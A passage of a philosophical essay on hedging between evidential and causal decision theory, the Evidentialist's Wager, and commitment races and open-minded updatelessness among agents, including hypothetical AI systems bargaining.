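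If people hedge without realising it, their judgements about Newcomb's problem are weaker evidence for EDT than they appear. When the stakes favour one-boxing by 99 to 1, anyone whose credence in EDT is above 1 per cent should take one box. MacAskill suggests a fairer test, with $10 in the transparent box and possibly $20 in the opaque one, so that with a perfect predictor each theory has $10 at stake. He feels almost no pull towards one-boxing in this case, and feels it only when the opaque box might hold about twenty times as much as the transparent one. By the formula, that corresponds to a credence in EDT of about 5 per cent. The idea of hedging was thus first used to argue for more confidence in CDT.

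### Evidence about people's judgements

MacAskill and colleagues report that they and some co-authors tested the claim about stakes and found that subjects were more likely to one-box when the stakes were higher for EDT than for CDT. But they mention the study in only one sentence and don't describe its design or give any figures, so it is hard to judge how strong the evidence is.

Other surveys didn't vary the stakes, but they suggest that people may instead take one box because they think their choice can affect the prediction. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reviews the earlier results. In 1974, 74 per cent of the 652 *Scientific American* readers who wrote in said they would one-box. In a 1979 experiment, 17 of 19 participants did. In 1992, Shafir and Tversky made the predictor a computer program to discourage people from thinking that their choice could affect the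 prediction, and 65 per cent of 40 participants one-boxed. The paper's first study also found a majority for one box. Its second study did more to rule out backwards causation and found a majority for two.

So at least some one-boxers may be causal decision theorists who suspect that their choice affects what is in the box. This suspicion would also make people sensitive to stakes. In High-Stakes Predictor I, an agent certain of CDT should give up the gum if it thinks there is even one chance in a thousand that doing so puts a cure in the box.

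Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has developed his own decision theory, raised a similar objection in response to High-Stakes Predictor II, a case MacAskill, writing as wdmacaskill (2013), described in *Meta Decision Theory and Newcomb's Problem*. Yudkowsky thought people take both boxes in this case because they can't imagine a perfect predictor. The expected values support this explanation. If the predictor errs once in a hundred times, the evidential expected value is 990,000 lives for taking one box and 1,010,000 for taking both, so EDT recommends taking both.

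MacAskill replies in his thesis that he would make the same judgements if ten thousand children's lives replaced the stick of gum. But a suspicion of just over 1 per cent that the choice affects the box would still explain his verdict in the first case, and a doubt of about half a per cent about the predictor would explain it in the second. The evidence from intuition is therefore fairly weak, though Almost Equal Amounts and Empty Box don't depend on it.

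*Normative uncertainty in Newcomb's problem* observes that someone who gives one-boxing theories a one in ten chance of being right may take one box when the payoffs differ by 1,000 to 1 but not when they differ by 2 to 1. In a survey, asking people what they would do is therefore different from asking which theory they believe.

### The Evidentialist's Wager

In 2021, MacAskill and four co-authors used hedging to defend acting on EDT. Their argument for altruists starts from a case they call Moral Newcomb. Box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B contains ten doses if the predictor expected the agent to take only Box B, and is otherwise empty. The predictor is right 99 per cent of the time.

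According to EDT, taking one box is worth 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives, and taking both is worth 0.01 × 11 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.1 lives. EDT therefore favours taking one box by 8.8 lives, while CDT favours taking both by 1 life. An agent that hedges should take one box if its credence in EDT is above 1 ÷ 9.8, or about 10.2 per cent.

The universe is probably very large, and many others in it may face similar choices and reason about them as the agent does. If the agent takes one box, that is evidence that these others will too, and an altruistic agent cares as much about the people they save as about the people it saves itself. So each other agent that faces the same problem and is sure to make the same choice raises the stakes by another 8.8 lives under EDT, but by nothing under CDT, since the agent's choice has no effect on anyone else's.

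| Other fully correlated agents | Lives at stake for EDT | Lives at stake for CDT | Credence in EDT needed to take one box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 8.8 | 1 | 10.2% |
| 11 | 105.6 | 1 | 0.94% |
| 99 | 880 | 1 | 0.11% |
| 9,999 | 88,000 | 1 | 0.0011% |

The correlation needn't be perfect. MacAskill and colleagues consider an agent with 1 per cent credence in EDT whose choice makes each correlated agent only 1 per cent more likely to do the same. It should take one box if there are at least 1,025 such agents. That is a small number compared with the 10¹⁶ people who could live on Earth in the future, an estimate they cite from Nick Bostrom. They accept, however, that the number of correlated agents is a difficult question on which reasonable people will disagree.

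They conclude that altruists who are unsure between the two theories should usually act as EDT recommends, even if they think CDT is much more likely to be right. The argument extends to any theory whose recommendations sometimes differ from CDT's because it accounts for correlations between agents that don't affect each other. One example is functional decision theory, under which an agent considers what would happen if every agent running the same decision procedure gave the same answer. But the argument doesn't extend to someone who only wants money for herself, because she has no reason to care what distant strangers find in their boxes, so her stakes don't change.

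### Whether the theories share a scale

Comparing 880 lives with 1 assumes that a life counts for the same amount under both theories. Justifying this kind of assumption is a well-known difficulty in moral philosophy, called the problem of intertheoretic comparisons. Suppose someone can save five people by pushing one to his death, and is torn between a view on which she should produce the best outcome and a view on which killing is forbidden. To hedge, she needs to know whether four extra deaths matter more on the first view than a killing does on the second, and she can't work that out from either view. Some theories don't even include a measure of how much better one act is than another. MacAskill calls these theories merely ordinal, because they only rank acts as best, second best and so on.

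The director's doubt about foreigners shows how weighing the theories can go wrong. Suppose we set her colleague aside, and she is unsure only whether to count foreign lives equally or not at all. If she counts them equally, the vaccine is better by 3,000 lives, and if she ignores them, the clinics are better by 1,000. If a life at home has the same value on both views, she should choose the vaccine when her credence in equality is above 25 per cent. But perhaps someone who cares only about her compatriots cares twice as much about each of them, because she has half as many people to care about. The clinics' lead would then be worth 2,000, and the threshold would rise to 40 per cent. She cannot find out which scale is right by learning more about the disease.

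MacAskill and colleagues think the problem is much easier for decision theories. They write the two expected values as

EEV(A) = Σᵢ P(Oᵢ | A) · V(Oᵢ)

CEV(A) = Σᵢ P(A ⇒ Oᵢ) · V(Oᵢ)

where P(Oᵢ | A) is the probability of an outcome given the act, and P(A ⇒ Oᵢ) is the probability that the outcome would occur if the agent were to perform the act. The theories disagree about which probability to use. They don't disagree about how good the outcomes are, so the same V belongs in both formulas. If a moral view supplies V, as it does for an altruist, it supplies it to both.

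Some decision theorists prefer to derive an agent's values from its preferences, but an agent can't have the preferences of both EDT and CDT at once. For these theorists, MacAskill and colleagues use a theorem by James Joyce that covers both theories. In Joyce's framework, an agent compares options on the supposition that something is true. Supposing a tautology, such as that it will either rain or not rain, adds no information and changes nothing, so the two theories agree about it, and this agreement is enough to fix a common scale.

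A critic might say that this unfairly favors EDT, and point to a similar problem in comparing the view that the best world has the highest total welfare with the view that it has the highest average. If we set the scale so that the two views agree about a world with one person, then in a world of a million people, giving everyone a little more welfare matters a million times as much on the total view. The total view will nearly always outweigh the average view, which suggests that we chose the scale badly.

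MacAskill and colleagues reply that their scale doesn't always favour EDT, and use a case called Evil Twin to show this. One box contains $10,000 for a good charity, and the other contains $20,000 for it if a 99 per cent reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box. On its own, this choice has $9,600 at stake according to EDT and $10,000 according to CDT. But the agent has an evil twin who is certain to choose the same way. The twin faces the same problem with half the money, and gives his winnings to an organisation that undoes the charity's work dollar for dollar. Taking one box is therefore evidence of $4,800 more harm than taking both, which reduces the amount at stake to $4,800 according to EDT but leaves it at $10,000 according to CDT.

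This seems a good answer for CDT and EDT, but it doesn't resolve the director's doubt about foreigners, which is a doubt about V itself. If she has already chosen a way to combine her moral views into one V, she can use it in both formulas, but making that choice is the hard part. Doubt about her prior is easier to handle because probabilities already share a scale. If she is evenly divided between starting from 80 per cent and starting from 10, she can use 45 per cent. She must still decide how much confidence to give each starting point.

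### When tiny credences decide

As the number of correlated agents grows, the credence in EDT needed to justify taking one box shrinks towards zero. An agent that gives EDT one chance in a million should still take one box if about 11.4 million others are each 1 per cent more likely to do the same. If 10¹⁶ people are still to live on Earth, about one in 880 million of them would be enough. It seems wrong for a theory the agent has almost ruled out to determine what it does.

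Moral philosophers call this fanaticism. Yudkowsky raised it too, under the name of Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands money and promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it outweighs the cost. MacAskill, writing as wdmacaskill, replied that the worry applies to every attempt to take doubt about standards into account, and that someone who answers Pascal's mugging by capping value should cap meta expected value as well. The reply is fair, but a cap weakens the wager. If the agent refuses to count more than 100 lives on either side of Moral Newcomb, it should take one box only if its credence in EDT is at least about 1 per cent, however many correlated agents there are. The wager would still influence people who take EDT seriously, but not those who are nearly certain that it is false.

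Another way to avoid fanaticism is to give up hedging and act on the theory one finds most likely, a rule known as My Favourite Theory. The agent then doesn't have to compare stakes, but an agent with 51 per cent credence in CDT would take the gum and give up a million lives. MacAskill and colleagues leave open whether an agent ought to hedge, and argue only that if it should, altruists should usually follow EDT. One of their reasons for leaving it open is that they can't say what kind of "ought" is involved. A person unsure about morality can ask what it is rational to do given her moral doubts, but CDT and EDT are already theories of what is rational.

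Their other reason is that an agent can also doubt the rule for hedging, then the rule for handling that doubt, and so on without end. Even meta decision theory comes in two versions, and MacAskill describes a case in which they disagree. Sophie has 51 per cent credence in EDT and 49 per cent in CDT. Taking one box is worth 2 million lives on either theory, while taking both is worth 1 million according to EDT and 3 million according to CDT. With her present credences, taking both is worth 0.51 × 1 + 0.49 × 3, or 1.98 million, so she should take one. But Sophie also thinks that what people do in such cases is good evidence about which theory is right, and that she is a typical person. If she takes both boxes, her credence in CDT will rise to 60 per cent. An evidential version of meta decision theory uses that figure, which makes both boxes worth 2.2 million, so she should take both. The two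 versions must disagree only very rarely.

### Agents correlated the other way

Other agents might tend to take two boxes when this agent takes one. Some might choose as it does but want the opposite, like the evil twin. If these agents were as numerous as those the wager relies on, their effects would cancel out. Little or nothing would then be at stake under EDT, so CDT would determine the choice.

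MacAskill and colleagues reply that an agent should expect most agents that resemble it to choose as it does, unless it has some reason to think it is special. They also think an exact balance between those who choose the same way and those who choose the opposite way would be a remarkable coincidence. If most chose the opposite way, EDT would recommend taking both boxes, and the stakes would still be high enough for EDT to determine the choice.

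The second reply is not enough on its own, because EDT depends on what the agent has reason to expect. An agent may be certain that the numbers are unequal, but if it has no idea which is larger, it has no reason to expect that taking one box goes with good results elsewhere. So the wager needs the first reply, or something like it. For evil twins, it needs some reason to think that agents who reason alike tend to want similar things.

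The agent has some reason to expect that more of its counterparts share its values than have opposite ones. It knows of at least one being that reasons as it does and shares its values, itself, and of none that reasons as it does and has opposite values. It might also expect creatures shaped by evolution to agree that suffering is bad, even if they disagree about much else. A slight imbalance is enough for the wager. An agent with 1 per cent credence in EDT and a million perfectly correlated counterparts, all with equal amounts at stake, should take one box if it expects 500,006 of them to share its values and 499,994 to have opposite ones. But the wager then depends on a difference of twelve in a million, which nobody can estimate.

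### Infinite worlds

Several leading cosmological theories imply that the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many exact copies of the agent. At first this undermines the wager, though it might seem to make it overwhelming. Infinitely many people are saved whether all the copies take one box or all take both. In ordinary arithmetic with infinite numbers the totals are equal, so EDT no longer ranks one choice above the other.

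MacAskill and colleagues use a rule called Expected Catching Up to restore the preference. Frank Arntzenius adapted the rule from work by Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan. The agent imagines itself at the centre of a region of space and time that grows without limit. One act is better than another if, beyond some size, its expected value within the region is always greater. EDT then favours taking one box, as long as every large enough region contains more correlated agents than anti-correlated ones. The stakes for EDT also grow without limit as the region grows, while the stakes for CDT remain at one life.

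Under this rule the agent doesn't need a precise common scale, because a quantity that grows without limit will eventually exceed a fixed one at any exchange rate. But for the same reason, any credence in EDT above zero is enough for EDT to decide the choice, so the fanaticism that was a matter of degree in a finite world becomes complete.

MacAskill and colleagues themselves point out another awkward consequence of the rule. If everyone were moved around in space, with no one made better or worse off, so that the people saved by anti-correlated agents were nearest, Expected Catching Up would favour taking both boxes. It seems odd that location should matter so much, and this contradicts the principle that two worlds are equally good if they contain the same people and everyone fares equally well in both. But Amanda Askell has shown that anyone who keeps that principle and some other plausible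 assumptions must accept that a great many infinite worlds can't be compared at all. MacAskill and colleagues therefore claim only that people who want to avoid that conclusion will probably end up with a view that supports the wager.

### Waiting as one of the acts

Hedging gives an agent an answer today, even about a choice it can't undo, but the quality of that answer depends on which acts the agent compares. If it compares only permanent acts and leaves out deciding later, it makes the mistake that Arrow and Fisher found in the analysis of dams.

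Suppose the director gives EDT only 20 per cent credence, so that hedging favours the clinics. A court then offers her another month to decide, but the delay would lead to 100 deaths whatever she finally chooses. Her colleague will still choose as she does. She would switch to the vaccine only if she learned that EDT is right, and the switch would then save 3,000 more lives. The test for waiting is the same as for moral doubt. If q is her chance of finding out within the month which theory is right, she should accept the offer if q × 0.2 × 3,000 is more than 100. That means she should wait if q is above one in six, and otherwise sign.

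Finding out which decision theory is correct can be nearly worthless when far more is at stake under one theory than under the other. Suppose an agent in Moral Newcomb has 10 per cent credence in EDT and 99 fully correlated counterparts. Under EDT, 880 lives depend on its choice. If it hedges, it will already take one box, so it would change its choice only if it learned that CDT is correct, and the change would save one more life. Since the agent thinks CDT is 90 per cent likely to be correct, even a guaranteed answer is worth only 0.9 of a life, which gives it little reason to wait.

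The agent might do better to study the other agents than to study decision theory. Suppose it thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that all 99 of them are evil twins. If they are, EDT favours taking both boxes by about 862 lives and CDT by 1, and taking one box loses about 87 lives in meta expected value. Finding out whether they are would be worth 5 per cent of that, or about 4.4 lives, nearly five times as much as finding out which decision theory is right.

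## The case for committing early

A rival who can watch or predict an agent may take advantage of its indecision, and by the time the agent has made up its mind, the best outcome may be out of reach. Studying other agents is harmless if they take no notice, as in Moral Newcomb, where the counterparts are far away and will never know that anyone has thought about them.

Fisher's proof that option value is never negative doesn't cover an agent facing a rival, because the rival might react while the agent deliberates. The proof applies to cases like a government studying a valley, where the valley doesn't react to the delay.

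*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019), a post written with future AI systems in mind, argues that consequentialists will feel pressure to commit before they have thought enough. Kokotajlo uses "consequentialist" narrowly, to mean an agent that chooses entirely by expected consequences and doesn't care how its options came about, even if they are bad because of someone's earlier malice.

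Kokotajlo describes such agents as both bullies and cowards, because they will threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate, and will give in to any credible threat. Concern for reputation usually restrains them. A consequentialist child, for example, will refuse to give a bully his lunch money if he expects that handing it over would invite more bullying. But if the stakes are high enough, or reputation matters little, the first agent to commit can largely control what the others do. Committing early also protects an agent from threats, because others gain nothing by threatening someone who has credibly committed never to give in.

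Kokotajlo counts a commitment as "first" if the other agent knows about it when choosing, regardless of when it was made, because agents adapt to the commitments they know about. A driver who threw out his steering wheel an hour ago gains nothing if the other driver hasn't noticed, but he may gain before he has even touched it if the other driver predicts that he will throw it out. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making a great many commitments at once, and thinks consequentialists have strong incentives to do it as soon as they can.

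Commitments can also make cooperation possible. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives the example of two AI systems in a Prisoner's Dilemma that each commit to cooperate if and only if the other has committed to the same strategy. An agent that is still deciding whether to commit can't take part.

### Chicken against a predictor

Macé and colleagues work through a game of Chicken in which Alice faces a predictor that knows her policy perfectly. The predictor moves first, and Alice sees its move before making her own. If the predictor swerves and she dares, she gets 0, her best result. If it dares and she swerves, she gets −1. If both dare, they crash and she gets −10.

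A normal predictor chooses its best response to what it expects of her. If Alice's policy is to give way, meaning that she swerves whenever the predictor dares, it will dare. If her policy is to dare whatever happens, it will swerve. But she might instead be facing a "crazy" predictor, which dares regardless of her policy. If p is the probability that the predictor is crazy, her two policies are worth

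Always dare: (1 − p) × 0 + p × (−10) = −10p

Give way: −1

Giving way is worth −1 for certain because both kinds of predictor will dare. Alice should therefore commit to daring only if p is below 1/10. (If the crazy predictor had never occurred to her, she would expect daring to cost nothing.)

If Alice is committed to daring, only the crazy predictor will dare against her. So if she sees the predictor dare, she knows she is about to crash, because her commitment requires her to dare anyway. The commitment is worthwhile only because of the cases in which the predictor doesn't dare and she avoids the crash.

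She also needs a value for p, which depends on how common reckless opponents are, and she may have met very few opponents. Suppose she is evenly divided between a prior on which p is 1/20 and one on which it is 1/5. On average p is 1/8, so daring is worth −1.25 and she should give way, which is worth −1. If she could first work out which prior to use, she would dare if p was 1/20, for −0.5, and give way if it was 1/5, for −1. Her average payoff would be −0.75, so settling the question is worth 0.25 to her.

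This assumes that the predictor does nothing while Alice thinks. Suppose instead that it expects an undecided Alice to swerve, which is reasonable because, without a commitment, she will prefer −1 to −10 once it has dared. It therefore dares before she has finished thinking. Even if she then concludes that p was 1/20 and that she should have committed to daring, she can no longer influence its move. She swerves and gets −1, so the gain of 0.25 is lost.

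In this example she has lost only the benefit of learning, because she would have given way in any case. Delay does more damage if she would otherwise have committed to daring. The second row of the table shows the result if she gives the lower figure a weight of 80 per cent.

| Weight on p = 1/20 | Dare, without further study | Give way, without further study | Study first, unobserved | Study first, while the predictor assumes she will swerve |
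| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | −1.25 | −1 | −0.75 | −1 |
| 80% | −0.80 | −1 | −0.60 | −1 |

At a weight of 80 per cent, Alice should commit to daring at once if she knows that the predictor will act on her indecision, because waiting would lower her expected payoff by 0.2. If she isn't sure, let d be the probability that it acts before she has finished studying the question. Waiting is then worth −0.6 − 0.4d, which is better than the −0.8 she expects from daring at once as long as d is below one half. So even if Alice is inclined to dare, she should study first unless the predictor is more likely than not to act while she is undecided. A more cautious predictor might swerve to avoid any risk of a crash, and then her delay would do no harm.

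### How learning can weaken a bargainer

Wei Dai raises a similar worry about an agent that spends too long simulating another before they bargain. Suppose Carol and Dan must agree how to divide $10, or both get nothing. Carol can simulate Dan's reasoning in detail, and Dan knows that she will keep going until she finds out what he will accept. He therefore commits to accepting no less than $9. Carol discovers this and gives him the $9, since $1 is better than nothing.

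Dan had reason to commit largely because Carol would keep thinking until she considered his commitment. If she had been sure to stop earlier, it would not have influenced her, and he would have ended up with nothing if she had insisted on half.

Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) lists ways true information can cause harm. The list, which *Types of information hazards* reproduces, includes the "commitment hazard", the risk that learning something will make it harder for an agent to commit credibly to a course of action. For example, a negotiator who learns how badly her firm needs a deal may no longer be able to threaten convincingly to walk away.

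*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that an agent should avoid learning about its rivals until it has committed. The post claimed that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could easily resist their influence by not simulating them until it had made its own commitment. The author soon added a note reporting a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and making a weaker claim, that if both sides race and their commitments overlap a little, the proposed scheme might stop the overlap from escalating into disaster.

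The advice is also hard to follow, because an agent can't easily avoid information unless it already has some idea of what that information is. Even elementary thinking about game theory gives an agent some idea of what a rival will probably do. An agent that postpones a choice to study decision theory will do a lot of this thinking, so its philosophical work could weaken its position.

Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that agents face a trade-off here. In the comments on the post, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a rational agent should never need to stay ignorant, unless somebody is willing to accept a loss to punish it for knowing something. An updateless agent can learn whatever it likes, because it responds to news as its past self would have wanted. For example, if Alice is committed to daring, she can safely watch what the predictor does, because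 nothing she sees will change her policy.

Soto agreed, and said the trade-off concerns whether an agent should let its later acts depend on what it learns. Doing so can help the agent respond well to some situations, but it may also let other agents exploit it. Whether to allow this depends on what the agent expects of others, so agents with different priors will decide differently, and they have to decide before they find out whether their priors were any good.

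One reader suggested that an agent should update on its own reasoning but remain updateless about what it observes. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly, which would help if it doubts its standards, since philosophy is mostly reasoning. Soto replied that the line between reasoning and observation isn't sharp, and that other agents might not follow the same rule. They may commit before reasoning further if they see an advantage in it. The reader accepted that an agent following the rule would sometimes lose out, but thought the rule was still worth following.

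I find the reader's position attractive, but it doesn't remove the pressure to commit early.

### When hasty commitments collide

Two agents can bind themselves in ignorance of each other. Take two ordinary drivers with Alice's payoffs, neither of whom can predict the other. If only one binds himself to dare, he gets 0, and the other sees this and swerves, for −1. If neither does, suppose they toss a coin to decide who swerves, which is worth −0.5 to each. Let r be the probability that the other driver binds himself. Then

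Bind now: −10r

Wait and see: −r − 0.5 × (1 − r)

Binding is better if r is below 1/19, or about 5 per cent. Two drivers who each put r at 1 per cent will both throw out their steering wheels and crash. Each does the arithmetic correctly but is wrong about the other, and gives up the chance to find that out by committing early.

Agents can end up in conflict even if they only want to protect themselves. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think for a while about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies heavily. One counts it as bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. Many years later they meet and fight an all-out war.

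These two standards can give very different results. Two farmers must divide 120 acres. One could use all of it and the other could use only 60, and each values every acre he can use equally. The Nash solution gives them 60 acres each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first farmer 80 and the second 40, so that each gets two thirds of what he could use. If the first has sworn to accept no less than 80 and the second no less than 60, they need 140 acres between them, and each sincerely believes that the other is demanding more than his fair share.

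Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents who see this coming may commit while they still know too little. They would do better as a group if they all learned more first, but each can gain by committing a little sooner than the rest. Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, but he thinks this may not hold for AI systems, because people can't bind themselves at will, whereas an AI system might only have to alter its code. He gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks how that would have gone if she could have committed to it. He is not certain that commitment races will be a serious problem, but thinks the stakes are high enough to justify much more work on preventing them. The Center on Long-Term Risk also warns that the ability to make credible commitments could lead several parties to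 lock in incompatible demands.

An agent can defend itself by making early demands unprofitable. Suppose Dan commits to demanding $6 of the $10, and Carol thinks $5 is fair. If her policy is to accept such a demand only four times in five, Dan will average $4.80, less than the $5 he would get by asking for half. He then has no reason to rush to commit first. But this policy is a commitment too, because once Dan has made his demand, Carol would do better to take the $4 than to risk getting nothing. It also works only if Dan adjusts his demand to it. If he believes that $6 is fair and has bound himself to insist on it, they will both get nothing one time in five.

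Greater intelligence may not solve the problem. According to Soto, Yudkowsky expects superintelligent agents to be clever enough to avoid such traps. Soto replies that intelligence helps most with tasks whose difficulty stays the same as the agent improves, such as beating a human at Go, whereas beating a copy of oneself doesn't get easier. More intelligent agents will find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to take slightly more than their share, and Soto sees no guarantee that coordination will improve faster.

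### What the case for haste assumes

Whether Alice should commit to daring also depends on her decision theory and on when she first considers the choice. The table shows what each theory recommends if she starts with p = 1/20.

| When Alice considers committing | CDT | EDT | Updatelessness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the predictor has made its prediction | Commit to daring | Commit to daring | Commit to daring |
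| After the prediction, but before she sees its move | Stay free to swerve | Commit to daring | Commit to daring |
| After she sees it dare | Swerve | Swerve | Dare |

If the predictor hasn't yet made its prediction, the theories agree, because Alice's commitment will influence what the predictor does. She can bind herself then without solving Newcomb's problem, although she still needs to know whether p is below 1/10.

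Once the predictor has made its prediction, a commitment can no longer affect it. According to CDT, Alice would only be giving up her chance to avoid a crash by committing. EDT still favors committing, because it is evidence that a normal predictor foresaw the commitment and swerved. After she has seen the predictor dare, committing can no longer be evidence that it swerved, and only updatelessness recommends daring.

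Weighing the theories at this last stage gives a fairly clear answer. According to both CDT and EDT, swerving is better by 9. An updateless agent judges by the prior, on which a policy of daring is better than giving way by only 0.5. If these amounts share a scale and u is Alice's credence in updatelessness, she should dare only if

u × 0.5 > (1 − u) × 9

which requires u to be above about 95 per cent. A predictor that knows she hedges in this way will expect her to swerve, and so will dare. Her doubt about decision theory therefore deprives her of the advantage of being updateless, unless she has already bound herself by some other means.

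She could avoid this by making herself updateless now, but that would mean acting on one of the theories she is unsure about. Soto accepts that updatelessness is what an agent needs if it only wants to maximise expected value according to its prior. But he thinks updateless agents will probably do worse on average in complex environments, because they may be stuck with mistaken early beliefs and fail to coordinate with agents that started with different ones. Macé and colleagues point out that a young agent's prior may be arbitrary or based on principles it would reject on reflection.

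The agents also can't escape by all using the correct decision theory to settle on the best outcome for everyone. Soto argues that this proposal begs the question, because the agents may disagree about what counts as best and there is no objective standard for choosing between decision theories. Kokotajlo has felt the temptation to choose early himself. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he had no way to bind himself to it.

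## Commitments that the agent may later revise

An agent can commit itself early in a way that still lets it act on ideas it has later. Suppose Carol, who has to divide $10 with Dan, fears a dispute and resolves to accept any offer above $2. She then hears about the policy of accepting unfair offers only some of the time, which makes low offers unprofitable for Dan. She would have chosen this policy if she had thought of it. She cannot switch to it if she resolved to accept anything above $2 whatever she might think of later. But she can switch and still keep her word if her resolution was to follow the policy she should have chosen at the outset, judged by everything she has thought of since.

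Macé and colleagues distinguish closed-mindedly updateless agents from open-mindedly updateless ones. Neither kind changes its policy in response to ordinary evidence, but they differ in how they respond to awareness growth, which occurs when an agent thinks of a possibility it had not considered before. A closed-minded agent ignores the new possibility, while an open-minded agent sets a new prior that includes it and works out which policy it should have adopted at the start.

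A closed-minded agent never changes its mind, but it can be left without instructions, for example if it commits to a move in a game and then discovers a rule that forbids it. Macé and colleagues suggest that it could then follow the nearest policy the rules allow, or be open-minded only in such cases.

### Alice thinks of the crazy predictor too late

Suppose when Alice plays Chicken, she has never imagined a crazy predictor, one that dares whatever her policy is. She therefore commits to daring and expects to get 0, her best result. Then the predictor dares, and she thinks of crazy predictors.

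A closed-minded Alice dares anyway and crashes, for −10. An agent that responds to evidence in the usual way swerves, for −1. An open-minded Alice asks what probability she should have given to a crazy predictor before the game began, had she thought of it then, without counting the predictor's move as evidence. If her answer is 2 per cent, a policy of daring was worth −0.2 and swerving was worth −1, so she still dares. If her answer is 20 per cent, daring was worth −2, so she swerves. The threshold is 10 per cent, the same as if she had known about crazy predictors all along.

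Macé and colleagues leave open how she should set this figure. If she split her credence evenly between the two kinds of predictor, she would get 50 per cent and swerve. They call this unrealistic, and suggest she might instead consider how evolution or a similar process shapes the opponents she could meet. The crazy predictor also stands in for more likely surprises, such as an opponent that has bound itself to a standard of fairness she has never considered.

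### Why an open-minded agent can be exploited

Suppose Alice would settle on 20 per cent. A normal predictor that foresees this knows she will swerve if it dares, so it dares. Alice thinks of the crazy predictor and swerves. If the thought of a crazy predictor could never have influenced her, the normal predictor would have swerved.

Macé and colleagues define two properties that one might want a revisable commitment to have. A commitment is optimal from the starting point if the agent follows the policy with the highest expected value on the prior it now thinks it should have had. It is free from exploitation through awareness growth if no opponent can profit by making the agent think of something that leads it to do worse against that opponent. The table shows how the two properties conflict at a prior of 20 per cent.

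| Alice's policy | Against a normal predictor (80%) | Against a crazy predictor (20%) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dare, whatever she thinks of | 0 | −10 | −2 |
| Swerve once she has thought of crazy predictors | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Alice can't get both 0 from the normal predictor and −1 from the crazy one, because by the time she chooses, both have made the same move and given her the same idea. A policy that saves her from the crazy predictor therefore lets the normal one exploit her. The same conflict can arise whenever an opponent can tell an agent something that changes its mind to the opponent's advantage, if the change is right on average but makes the agent do worse against that opponent.

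Each property has its own version of open-minded updatelessness. An agent that follows the ex-ante optimal version always adopts the policy that looks best from the starting point. An agent that follows the unexploitable version does the same unless the change would make it exploitable, in which case it keeps a policy that was acceptable before its awareness grew. Macé and colleagues prefer the first version because they think the second puts too much weight on avoiding exploitation. Under the second version, Alice in the table would have to accept an expected loss of 2 instead of 1 just to deny a normal predictor its advantage. Open-mindedness also leaves her no worse off than full awareness would have. If she had started with a 20 per cent prior for crazy predictors, she would have chosen to give way, and a normal predictor would still have dared against her.

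But the ex-ante optimal version does give opponents a reason to behave strangely. Someone who wants Alice to back down might do something she has never imagined, hoping she will decide such people are common. Seeing the behaviour isn't supposed to raise her prior, so the trick fails if she would have put such opponents at 2 per cent before the game. But once she has seen the behaviour, she may find it difficult to judge how likely she would have thought it beforehand.

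### How long to keep paying Omega

The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski also supports open-mindedness, but on the grounds that a strictly updateless agent may never learn what kind of world it lives in. His *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2024) begins with a variation on Nesov's story. Omega's coin has come up tails, and the agent hands over $100. A week later, Omega asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss, and says it will keep asking every week forever. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 for every week in which the agent would have given up $100.

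An updateless agent pays every week, as long as it can afford to, because by its prior the hundredth payment is as good a deal as the first. Demski expects that many readers would happily pay at first but feel foolish by the hundredth week. For readers who wouldn't feel foolish, he replaces the coin with a binary digit of π. The agent then pays every week for the sake of an impossible world in which that digit is different.

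Puzzles like this usually stipulate that the agent's prior fits the problem. Demski points out that a real agent would have to learn which problem it faces, which requires a broad prior that includes some very odd worlds. One of his examples is Lizard World, where lizards richly reward anyone whose policy is to respond to evidence in the usual way. An updateless agent that has lived on Earth all its life and knows there are no such lizards will still refuse to pay Omega if its original prior gave Lizard World enough weight. Even a small weight can be enough. With Nesov's amounts and a prior of 1 per cent for Lizard World, paying Omega is worth about $4,900 on average, so the agent will refuse if the lizards' reward is more than about $490,000.

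Demski considers a rule he calls Eventual Learning, under which the agent can be updateless about any fact for a while but must eventually take it into account. Suppose the agent waits a year before taking the coin toss into account. It will pay Omega 52 times, for a total of $5,200, and then stop. Before the toss, this policy was worth $257,400 on average. If Omega tossed a new coin every week, the agent would never stop paying, because each toss would be recent. Demski uses Eventual Learning to show that strict updatelessness can prevent learning, but he doesn't claim that rationality requires the rule.

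Demski also sketches an approach in which the agent's hypotheses bargain with one another. Suppose Omega will come five times and the agent has $500. He chooses the number of payments that maximises the product of the agent's final wealth if the coin came up heads and its final wealth if it came up tails.

| Payments | Wealth if heads | Wealth if tails | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
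| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The conclusion that the agent should pay twice depends on Demski's assumption that each side would have nothing if they failed to agree. If each would instead keep its $500, the tails side could only lose by paying and would refuse. Demski accepts that the side that pays gains nothing from this deal alone, so the deal would have to be part of a larger bargain, which he hasn't worked out.

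One reader of the post objected that odd worlds are a problem for every Bayesian. If someone starts out confident enough that a god will reward her after death for never eating apples, she will never eat one. Demski answered that an agent that responds to evidence can at least become less confident in such a god, whereas for an updateless agent only the starting probability matters. Another reader suggested that worlds that punish a policy might balance those that reward it. Demski agreed that he had overstated the problem, though he doubted that everything would cancel out.

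### Not knowing which prior to use

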